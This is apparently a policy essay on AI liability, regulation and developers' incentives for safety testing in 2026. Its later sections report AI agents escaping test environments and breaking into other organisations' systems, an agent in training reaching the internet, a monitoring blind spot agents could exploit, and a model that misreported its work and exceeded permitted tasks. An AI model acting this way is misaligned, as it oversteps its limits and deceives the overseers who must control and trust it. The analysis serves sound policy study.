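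This history is better evidence of what governments want than the present laws alone. Legislators in both states voted for a duty to stop, and in both states the governor opposed the bill as passed. So the lack of such a duty does not show that lawmakers overlooked it or thought testing was enough.

### Paying for harm

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

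Before the withdrawal, the EU had revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury or property damage. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would have to rely on other laws.

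In the United States, victims can sue under ordinary state law. California made this a little easier in 2025 with AB 316, which bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. None of the state AI laws in the table requires a developer to compensate anyone for harm its model causes.

The size of a fine also matters. Suppose the amounts in the earlier algebra are in millions of dollars, the company's turnover is $20 billion, and every misaligned release leads to the maximum fine.

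| Largest fine | Amount in the example | Managers release below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 7.98% |
| SB 1047, if computing for training cost $1 billion | $100 million | 6.7% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3.6% |

The SB 53 penalty makes almost no difference to the managers' decision, though it could still embarrass the company, and several violations could bring several penalties. The EU fine cuts the threshold by more than half, but only if the managers expect the AI Office to impose it. If they think there is a one in ten chance of that, the expected fine is $60 million, and the threshold falls only to about 7.1%.

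### What regulators have done so far

These powers were first tested when AI agents escaped from testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models. The Commission had found the information the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

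On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in Lisbon that the Commission was asking because it still lacked a full picture despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

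Any duty to report is limited because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. This is also a reason to fund detection, since better monitoring inside companies would have given the AI Office more to act on.

In November, Virkkunen was still describing an investigation as a possibility, although some headlines had called the October requests an investigation. The EU had announced no breach of the Act and no sanction in these cases.

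It may be hard for the EU to impose one. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents that escaped were being tested. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the Act does not cover the testing phase, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide. If the Act does not apply, the EU's strongest powers do not cover one way in which misaligned AI has already caused harm.

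In the United States the lead agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson later confirmed them (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In the latest public step in the probe, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching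 its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive. This could matter for the discounted route. If the invented company advertised its agent as safe while holding nine transcripts of it copying passwords, its managers could not escape liability just by showing that they sincerely believed the results were an artefact.

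Consumer law has limits too. It fits a customer who relied on an advertisement better than a business like Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can order the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

Eight state attorneys general have gone further against OpenAI, though over a different problem. On 14 October they sued the company under consumer protection law for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The case could lead to penalties, but the alleged harm does not depend on the chatbot having goals that OpenAI did not intend.

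Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials co-chaired by the FTC's chairman, also announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents. Congress has not passed a law that sets penalties for companies that don't.

Australia's parliamentary inquiry is further from enforcement, because parliamentary committees there can question witnesses and recommend laws but cannot fine a developer or take its model off the market.

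### Whether governments favour detection

Government budgets favor detection over accountability. The four testing institutes receive about $102 million a year, and none can block a model's release. But budgets understate spending on accountability, because enforcement rarely has its own line. If the FTC assigned 40 people to its probe at $250,000 each a year, the $10 million cost would equal CAISI's whole 2026 allocation but would not appear in a list of AI safety funding. The cost of the EU AI Office's staff is hard to count for the same reason. Including such costs would narrow the gap, but enforcement would need to cost about $100 million a year to close it, and the known cases do not suggest spending on that scale.

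California and New York favour disclosure in their AI laws, and both rejected versions that banned unreasonably dangerous releases. Their current laws set few requirements for how well a company tests its models, so they are not detection laws. The EU imposes the broadest duties and has the power to withdraw a model, but by early December it had not used that power on any general-purpose model. Even on 2 December, when the nudification ban took effect, the Commission's first step under a separate law was to ask app stores, a search engine and Meta for information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

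These powers are new, and regulators normally gather evidence before they punish anyone, so four months without a fine is weak evidence that the EU will never impose one. It is better evidence of what developers faced during 2026, when they had to answer questions but no regulator ordered them to withdraw a model.

American federal law may change after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. One bill that could change it is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would let states keep stricter laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The reporting, disclosure and audit rules would strengthen developers' duties to detect and disclose problems. Leadership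 Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, as well as liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

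## Whether detection constrains developers less than accountability

Researchers publish far more on detection than on accountability, and governments spend more on it. One political explanation is that developers prefer tests because tests leave the decision to release with them, while a duty to stop or pay takes part of that decision away. This explanation holds only if developers have enough influence over funders and lawmakers to direct effort into tests, and if tests constrain developers less than duties do.

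### What a test costs the company that runs it

At a 5% chance of misalignment, the managers of the hypothetical company would pay up to 23 for a perfect test. If a regulator instead banned any launch with a chance of misalignment above 1%, they would have to wait, which would lower their expected payoff by 15, from 75 to 60. They would therefore pay to avoid the ban.

If managers are free to ignore the result of a test their company runs privately, the test costs the company money but does not otherwise constrain it. The result may still stop a launch, but only by persuading the managers that stopping is in the company's interest.

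A test becomes a burden once other people can act on the result. Suppose courts would treat a company as careless if it launched after a failed test, lowering the value of a misaligned launch from −400 to −700. A failed test would then raise the managers' estimate of the risk and lower the highest risk they would accept from 8% to 5%. Managers who foresee this may decide not to run the test.

### The case against evaluations

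A campaigner who wants governments to ban superintelligent AI has argued that evaluations are harmful and that donors should stop funding them. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute rely on others to keep dangerous models off the market. The campaigner knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted before release.

The campaigner also thinks evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place. A company may now keep developing AI until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, even though leading experts have warned that AI development could end in human extinction. Evaluators also depend on the companies they test, which decide who gets access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. Insiders told the campaigner that they would lose their access if they criticised a company in public.

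The campaigner advises an advocacy group that competes for the same donors, and recommends it as a better use of their money. The argument about access does not depend on that interest, though, and none of the published replies really answers it. One defender compared evaluators to financial regulators, who often hire from banks because few other people understand banking. This is a fair reply to complaints about where evaluators used to work, but it does not address access, because a bank can't shut out its regulator for criticizing it.

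The same defender pointed out that the EU, New York, California, Texas and South Korea have AI laws, and that evaluators helped get some of them passed. This is true, but none of the laws that bind the largest developers requires them to pass a test before launch. Another reader thought that working evaluators make it easier to pass a strict law, since legislators would only have to make cooperation with them compulsory. The strength of that argument depends on how much rules need good measurement to work.

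A third reader suggested that people like doing evaluations because an evaluator only explains facts, which seems cooperative, while regulation and advocacy cause conflict. Someone replied that this is true unless the results require action that developers won't like.

The analyst who sorted Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants shared the campaigner's worry that nobody would act on evaluation results, but a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy disagreed. The grantmaker wrote that evaluations show people what models can do and how fast they are improving, which can make people more willing to pay for safeguards. On this view, tests constrain developers through persuasion, which is slower than a legal duty and harder to trace.

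### Getting used to bad results

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, is a more sympathetic critic. He calls evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy and wants them to succeed, but he worries that their political position is weak. He thinks they have won support partly because they are inoffensive. They seem scientifically neutral, every political camp can accept them in principle, and they burden industry little as long as the requirements stay low. This account nearly matches the premise of the political explanation.

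He also thinks that the less useful kind of test is rewarded more. Journalists and founders like dramatic findings about what a model can do. Developers do too, up to a point, because a frightening hacking score is also evidence of a powerful product. Tests of what a model tends to do provide more evidence about misalignment, but they make poor headlines. Scheming in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as scheming in 50%.

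Leicht mainly fears that everyone will get used to inaction. If a company publishes an alarming result and launches anyway, and nothing terrible happens, people learn that alarming results don't matter. When evaluators later ask for a halt, opponents can cite the earlier warnings. He also thinks evaluators are in an awkward position however their results are read. If the results show serious present danger, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. If they only show a worrying trend, the drama around each new model is excessive and wastes credibility. Leicht believed the second reading when he wrote, around the time of OpenAI's o1.

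He wants every evaluation to lead to a recommendation, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and to make clear whether a finding concerns the model itself or the direction of progress. The recommendations would still be only advice, but they would make it obvious when a company had gone against them. The company would then find it harder to present a risk it had accepted as a disagreement about a test.

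### What companies gain from each kind of research

Developers have very different reasons to like or dislike different kinds of detection, which the premise treats as one thing. Besides counting papers, Delaney and colleagues asked what companies stand to gain from each kind of research. They considered its effect on a company's reputation, its connection to current or future regulation, and whether it makes products more useful. The table gives six of their eleven categories.

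| Research | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Helps avoid prohibited output | Large gain |
| Interpretability | 19 | Invisible to most customers, attractive to recruits | May hasten rules, or give a lead under them | Indirect, possibly large |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety, unless the model fails | Helps satisfy regulators, and lets companies shape the tests | May show how to make models more capable |
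| Power-seeking | 3 | Small for now | Hard to regulate directly | May limit what products can do |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public | May prompt rules and raise liability | Small |
| Control of untrusted AIs | 0 | Mostly among experts | None known | Could allow use of a misaligned model |

Several governments are considering rules that would require companies to explain certain decisions their AI makes. Such rules are hard to apply while nobody can explain the decisions, so a company that makes progress in interpretability may bring them nearer. If the rules are coming anyway, that progress would give the company a head start on its competitors. Delaney and colleagues do not say which effect is stronger. Interpretability was the second-largest category in their study, so any fear of regulation did not put companies off much, though the researchers suggest that Anthropic's particular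 history and values may explain a lot of the interpretability work.

Developers have good reason to avoid one kind of detection research, which is building model organisms, or AI models that are flawed on purpose. These models can provide clear evidence of deception, which legislators might use. A company that has shown how its products could be unsafe is also more likely to lose a negligence case when one of them fails. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting this work, although they noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered it.

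The number of papers on a topic depends more on whether the research makes products useful than on whether it is detection. Research on human feedback, which made products better, had the most papers. Research on power-seeking, which is partly detection and might make products worse, had three. This is only a loose test of the theory, because the same people judged the incentives and counted the papers. They also left out the values of company leaders and staff, reasoning that nobody could say how those would affect the choice of topic. And they studied only technical research, so they did not ask what a company would gain from work on liability or duties to stop. Such work does not make products more useful, and a company that supported it would be helping to limit its own choices.

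Accountability also affects how much detection companies do. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other. One reason they give is that nobody would know which developer to blame, so neither reputation nor regulation pushes companies to study the problem. (Google DeepMind had done some relevant work that their search missed.)

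### Tests that are easy to pass

If a company can design its own test, the test may constrain it very little. Delaney and colleagues think developers may want to research evaluations themselves for this reason. Some of their influence would be harmless, such as making a test fit the company's normal procedures, but a company could also design an evaluation that looks rigorous and is easy to pass.

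Hiring an outside evaluator solves only part of the problem, because developers may prefer evaluators who set easier tests. This gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Accountants who audit companies' finances have the same incentive, and some have acted on it. Delaney and colleagues conclude that governments and philanthropists should support evaluations regardless of how much evaluation the companies do themselves. So one response to weak detection is to add more detection that developers don't pay for.

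Companies' published results are consistent with this worry, but they don't prove it. An independent analyst reviewed the test reports for models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released in the first half of 2025, and found that in most cases the companies did not explain why their results, many of which looked strong, meant that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biological tests. OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the danger threshold, but did not say what result would have reached it.

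The analyst also thought that companies were getting less out of their models than they could. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks, though METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version on the same tasks. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Haste would explain these gaps as well as self-interest does, and DeepMind corrected its own figure. But whatever the cause, a developer that underestimates its model is free to release it.

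### What developers did in 2026

The campaigner's claim that evaluations never delay a release was easier to defend before 2026. The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's seven main decisions about whether to hold back a release, all of which the companies made themselves.

| Decision | Trigger | Outside pressure | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None public | Competition | None, and it avoids a future cost |
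| August: OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Public alarm | Two weeks of that training |
| August: Anthropic reports pausing higher-risk training environments | Break-ins by its models during tests | Public alarm | Several weeks of that training |
| Early September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" rating for hacking ability | Competition, new EU powers | Restrictions on some uses |
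| September: OpenAI stops training its most capable models | An agent in training reaches the internet | Scrutiny of earlier escapes | 11 days |
| 28 September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own alignment tests | The same scrutiny | A missed October launch |
| 30 November: Anthropic delays its next model | Worries about unauthorised hacking | FTC and EU inquiries, alarmed staff | At least six weeks |

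OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the view that detection constrains developers less than accountability. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". No regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* describes this as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

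So a test can hold back a release even when the developer has no duty to act on the result. But this was an easy case. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could keep selling it, so it could more easily wait. The flaw was also bad for business, because customers who hand over a long task want an honest report of what the agent did and don't want it to do work they didn't ask for. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Delaying the release would have been harder if customers had liked the flaw or never noticed it.

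OpenAI was also under pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had got into an Australian health database. The EU's AI Office had begun requesting information from developers five weeks before the decision, and the FTC confirmed its investigation two days after. The managers may have acted on the test alone, or because a launch that went wrong that autumn would have been ruinous. By 18 November OpenAI was describing the model as delayed, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI has since released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra.

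GPT-6 Astra fits the premise better. OpenAI rated it Critical because, given the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding it. OpenAI then released it with restrictions on what users could do. Later the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating and released that too. This is close to what Leicht feared, that the top rating would become a normal part of a launch. In OpenAI's defence, a developer can block most customers from using a model's hacking ability, but it can't easily make an agent that misreports its own work safe by limiting who uses it.

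The September pause shows how quickly detection can work. On 20 September an agent in training, which should have had no internet access, found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

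OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws and had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was a real constraint, but OpenAI decided when to start it, what repairs were enough, and when to end it.

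Anthropic's latest delay may be the most expensive. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company is developing new protections and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic was seeking investors at the time. It has not published the cost, but even if the new model had added only $10 million a month to its revenue, a six-week delay would cost about $14 million, or 14 times California's largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. American developers probably gave up more money voluntarily in 2026 than they lost to any AI safety law.

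Anthropic also asked for federal pauses in AI training. Developers could support such a rule even if accountability is what they most want to avoid, because they lose much less by stopping when their competitors must stop too. In the invented example, a rival's launch cut the value of waiting from 60 to 10, and a rule for everyone would restore most of that value.

The clearest evidence the other way is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Under this policy, Anthropic's response to the same danger depends on its rivals' progress. Since January, SB 53 had made it an offence for a large developer to break its own published framework,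 which gives developers a reason to promise less. Nobody has shown that this was Anthropic's motive, but the law did not prevent the change.

Anthropic loosened its promise before the break-ins became public and before the AI Office could enforce anything. Most of the restraint came afterwards. The break-ins and the AI Office's new powers came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the restraint each caused.

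### Disagreement inside the companies

By November many of the people closest to the tests thought the companies were not doing enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises her report, some of them thought researchers could still fix the problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. The sources also said that some advanced models hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations. Some feared that executives would put commercial interests first.

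These employees are anonymous, and because the models are unreleased, nobody outside the companies can check how dangerous they are. But if the employees are right, the companies have already detected the danger, and better tests would mostly add to evidence that managers already have. The dispute is about whether to stop, and accountability work is supposed to settle disputes of that kind.

Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe. This is a good point, and it means the delays offered only limited protection. OpenAI's agents caused damage during tests and training, before any release. A company that shelves a model can still use it for its own research, so a rule that applied only to releases would miss some of the risk.

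### When a test result binds

A test result is harder to ignore if the company has decided in advance what it will do about it. Suppose a test raises the invented managers' estimated risk of misalignment from 2% to 12%. If they have committed to a limit of 8%, they wait. Without that commitment, a rival's launch that week raises their limit to 18%, and they launch despite the result.

A written threshold works only if it is specific and the company can't easily change it. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its commitment. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had missed a bar, and the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. But OpenAI had not named the evaluations when the news broke, so outsiders could not tell whether it had set the bar beforehand. OpenAI did set a threshold for hacking ability in advance, and crossing it led to safeguards instead of a halt.

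OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the largest developers agree on a capability level beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees. A shared limit would be harder to change than one a developer sets for itself, and developers could no longer use a rival's upcoming launch as an excuse to change it. Inc. Russia notes that the industry has no binding agreement of this kind.

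Thresholds are also harder to write for misalignment than for hacking. Leicht imagines trying to define how much scheming should keep a model off the internet. Safety advocates would say that a model had crossed the threshold as soon as testers got it to scheme. Their opponents would call the test a toy example, because the testers had set the model up to misbehave. Leicht recommends relying more on tests of how a model behaves without special prompting. The GPT-6.1 Astra tests seem to have been closer to this kind, which may be one reason OpenAI did not explain them away.

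Publication makes a result harder to ignore, because customers, employees and courts can respond to it. After OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, it could hardly release the model without saying what had changed. But publication can also discourage a company from looking for bad results, especially if it expects to face a negligence claim. A company has less room to avoid the problem if both testing and publication are mandatory.

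Outside testers helped find problems in 2026 but did not decide anything. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. OpenAI did not withdraw the model. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found, among other weaknesses, a trick agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The groups had not verified this, and they published their findings three weeks after training resumed.

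OpenAI's repairs show that outside testing can change what a developer does, so the campaigner's complaint is overstated. The complaint that outside testers depend on the developer is stronger, because METR and Redwood could inspect only what OpenAI let them see and could not delay the restart until they had checked the repairs.

In principle, a regulator with the power to act could have made the developer wait. It could also step in when managers believe a bad test result and launch anyway. But a legal duty does not always constrain developers more than a test does. The SB 53 fine barely changed the hypothetical managers' threshold, while a well-publicised test failure might prevent a product launch. The EU's powers are much stronger, but they may not cover agents that escape from a test. It is therefore unclear whether any regulator could have ordered OpenAI's September pause or decided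 when it should end.

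## Whether developers' interests explain the allocation

Developers may prefer tests to legal duties, but that preference can explain why detection gets more effort only if developers influence the people who fund research and write laws. They have at least five possible ways to do so. Developers decide who can study their models, exchange staff with the organisations that test them, pay for some outside research, spend money on politics, and take public positions on bills. Several other explanations for the emphasis on detection don't involve developers, and some of them come from the grantmakers.

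### Access to models and movement of staff

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. Researchers who study a model after release have more freedom, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* points out that companies still keep their safety incident reports and internal test results private. When companies work with universities, they typically restrict what the researchers can see and require approval before publication.

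This lets developers limit some kinds of accountability research. To find out whether managers ignored a warning, for example, a researcher would need the company's own records, which a court might later use against it. But a legal scholar can write about who should pay for an AI agent's break-in without access to the agent. Control over access may therefore explain why so few outsiders study what companies knew, but not why so few funders support work on liability.

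People have moved in both directions between companies and the organisations that check or fund safety work. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had both worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, whose organisation Resolution received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million. He later joined Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic.

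Connections like these could make people reluctant to criticise old colleagues or to fund a campaign against them. They could also just reflect where people learn how these models work. Some former employees become critics. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI and warned US senators about its safety practices in 2024. He was at METR when he worked on Sharkey and colleagues' review of interpretability.

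Luke Muehlhauser, who has led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and posts online as lukeprog, has acknowledged that some policy groups may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. He has also written that the leading companies are creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that groups funded on his team's advice regularly push for policies that nearly all of these companies seem to oppose. He later posted examples of staff and grantees criticising developers, which he called a convenience sample. The examples show that a grantee can criticise a developer and keep its funding, but not how many grantees hold back.

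### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case of developers paying for outside safety research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with other donors in October 2023, and it has more than $10 million. The other donors were Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two traditional charities, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The four companies also founded the Forum, an industry body.

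The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first went entirely to researchers whom the fund had approached to develop new ways of evaluating models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In the second, 11 of more than 100 applicants shared just over $5 million, an average of about $455,000 each. The table sorts the second-round grants by their project titles, as listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

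| Kind of project | Recipients | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much AI helps people do a task | Faculty AI, FAR.AI, FutureHouse, Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, SecureBio, University of Illinois | 7 |
| Monitoring AI agents for scheming | Apollo Research | 1 |
| Overseeing networks of AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | 1 |
| Detecting biological threats | California Institute of Technology | 1 |
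| Sanctions within groups of AI agents | University of Toronto | 1 |

Eight of the 11 projects are about detection, counting seven evaluations of some kind and Apollo's monitors. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 is about what developers should have to do. The one project about sanctions concerns AI agents, not the companies that make them. Most of the evaluations deal with hacking or biology, and Apollo's project is the only one plainly about misalignment.

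This is weaker evidence than it looks that developers' money buys detection, because the fund did not review and reject many accountability projects. Its founders set it up to support independent evaluations, and its calls for proposals followed that purpose. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for benchmarks, forecasts and studies comparing people who use AI with people who don't. It accepted only technical research lasting up to a year, with a budget of at most $600,000, so a legal study of developers' liability would not have qualified.

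The fund also pays only for research on versions of a model that the developer has already deployed, so if the invented company's agent had a hidden flaw, a grantee could discover it only after launch. This restriction is convenient for developers, who don't have to show unreleased models to anyone. It also makes grantees less dependent on developers, since customers can already use a deployed model.

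The fund has become less independent of the companies whose products it pays to have tested. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it at first and promised in its call for proposals that applicants could criticise the companies and still receive money. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over. Nothing public suggests that the Forum has used this position to protect the companies, and most of the money may already have been paid out.

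The AI Safety Fund is too small to explain the general pattern. Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times as much in August 2026 alone. The field-wide dataset lists $9.2 million for the fund under evaluations. Other private donors gave about $29 million, including Open Philanthropy's 2024 benchmark grants. At most a quarter of this private money therefore came through the company-backed fund, and Tallinn and the foundations supplied some of that quarter.

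Companies have also supported research other than detection. Anthropic is among the backers of Britain's Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million, more than three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Alignment work also suits developers because it makes their products better. None of this company money has gone mainly to work on duties to stop or pay.

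### Lobbying, elections and positions on bills

Developers' influence on legislation is easier to document. When California was debating SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI wrote to the bill's author opposing it, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most capable models. Anthropic objected to giving the state the power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred, and asked legislators to focus on companies that caused catastrophes. Legislators narrowed this power. Anthropic's chief executive then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it.

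Anthropic's request moved the bill away from early enforcement and towards liability. The earlier algebra shows why a developer could prefer liability. Suppose managers put the chance of misalignment at 2%. Releasing the system is worth 90 to them on average, and waiting is worth 60. If liability doubled their loss from a misaligned release, from 400 to 800, it would lower their average payoff by 8. A rule that made them wait would lower it by 30. With these figures, a company prefers liability whenever it puts the chance of misalignment below about 4%. Companies that are confident in their products, rightly or wrongly, may therefore resist a requirement to stop much more strongly than they resist liability.

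Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not prove that the companies persuaded him, because several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. But the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out were mostly the ones that would have burdened developers, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Developers can also influence a law by writing the document that it later enforces. Before SB 53 existed, a critic of AI companies' policy work warned that turning a company's safety framework into law would limit legislators to mechanisms that companies had already thought of and could accept. The critic also thought that safety advocates treated the companies' policy teams more leniently than lobbyists in other industries are treated, because many of the teams' members came from the advocates' own circles. SB 53 does make each company follow a framework that it wrote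 itself. The legislature may have chosen this because it was the strongest rule that Newsom would sign, but that would still reflect company influence if the companies had shaped his view.

People connected to developers also spend money on elections. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which at the time still contained a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026, but most of the election money from developers and their leaders has opposed strict state laws.

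Sharkey and colleagues complain that lobbyists have used modest progress in interpretability, a kind of research meant to detect danger, to argue against regulating AI. In 2023, for example, Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that people cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions. Interpretability researchers did not think so, and the problem remains unsolved. This is probably the most direct evidence that opponents of accountability gain from detection research, although the researchers did nothing to encourage this use of their work.

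Companies have taken a softer line on regulation in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic backed some California bills, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, so neither company is simply opposed to regulation. But OpenAI has preferred national rules since at least 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. A national law could be stricter than California's laws, or it could replace them with something weaker. OpenAI's call therefore counts against the political explanation only if the company also accepts letting an outside body stop a release.

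### What the funders say

Grantmakers explain their choices mostly by a shortage of staff. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that having too few grantmakers had limited its technical spending, partly because it had struggled to hire people with technical skills. His team had also looked for good projects it was missing and was surprised to find so few ready to start. In *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post, the head of the technical safety team estimated that the team could easily double its grants with more staff.

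That post also described the governance team as short-staffed. A general shortage would hold back both kinds of work, so it can't by itself explain a preference for detection. But it could favour detection indirectly, because a small team can judge a hundred similar benchmark proposals faster than it can investigate ten very different policy groups. Most of the evaluation money in 2024 did come from one call for proposals.

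Muehlhauser gives several reasons why even a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly may need more money. The group may want to depend less on one donor, its next project may fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard, or it may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant. Staff may also not have reached its application yet. If a good accountability group has no grant, an observer could easily mistake a backlog for developers' influence.

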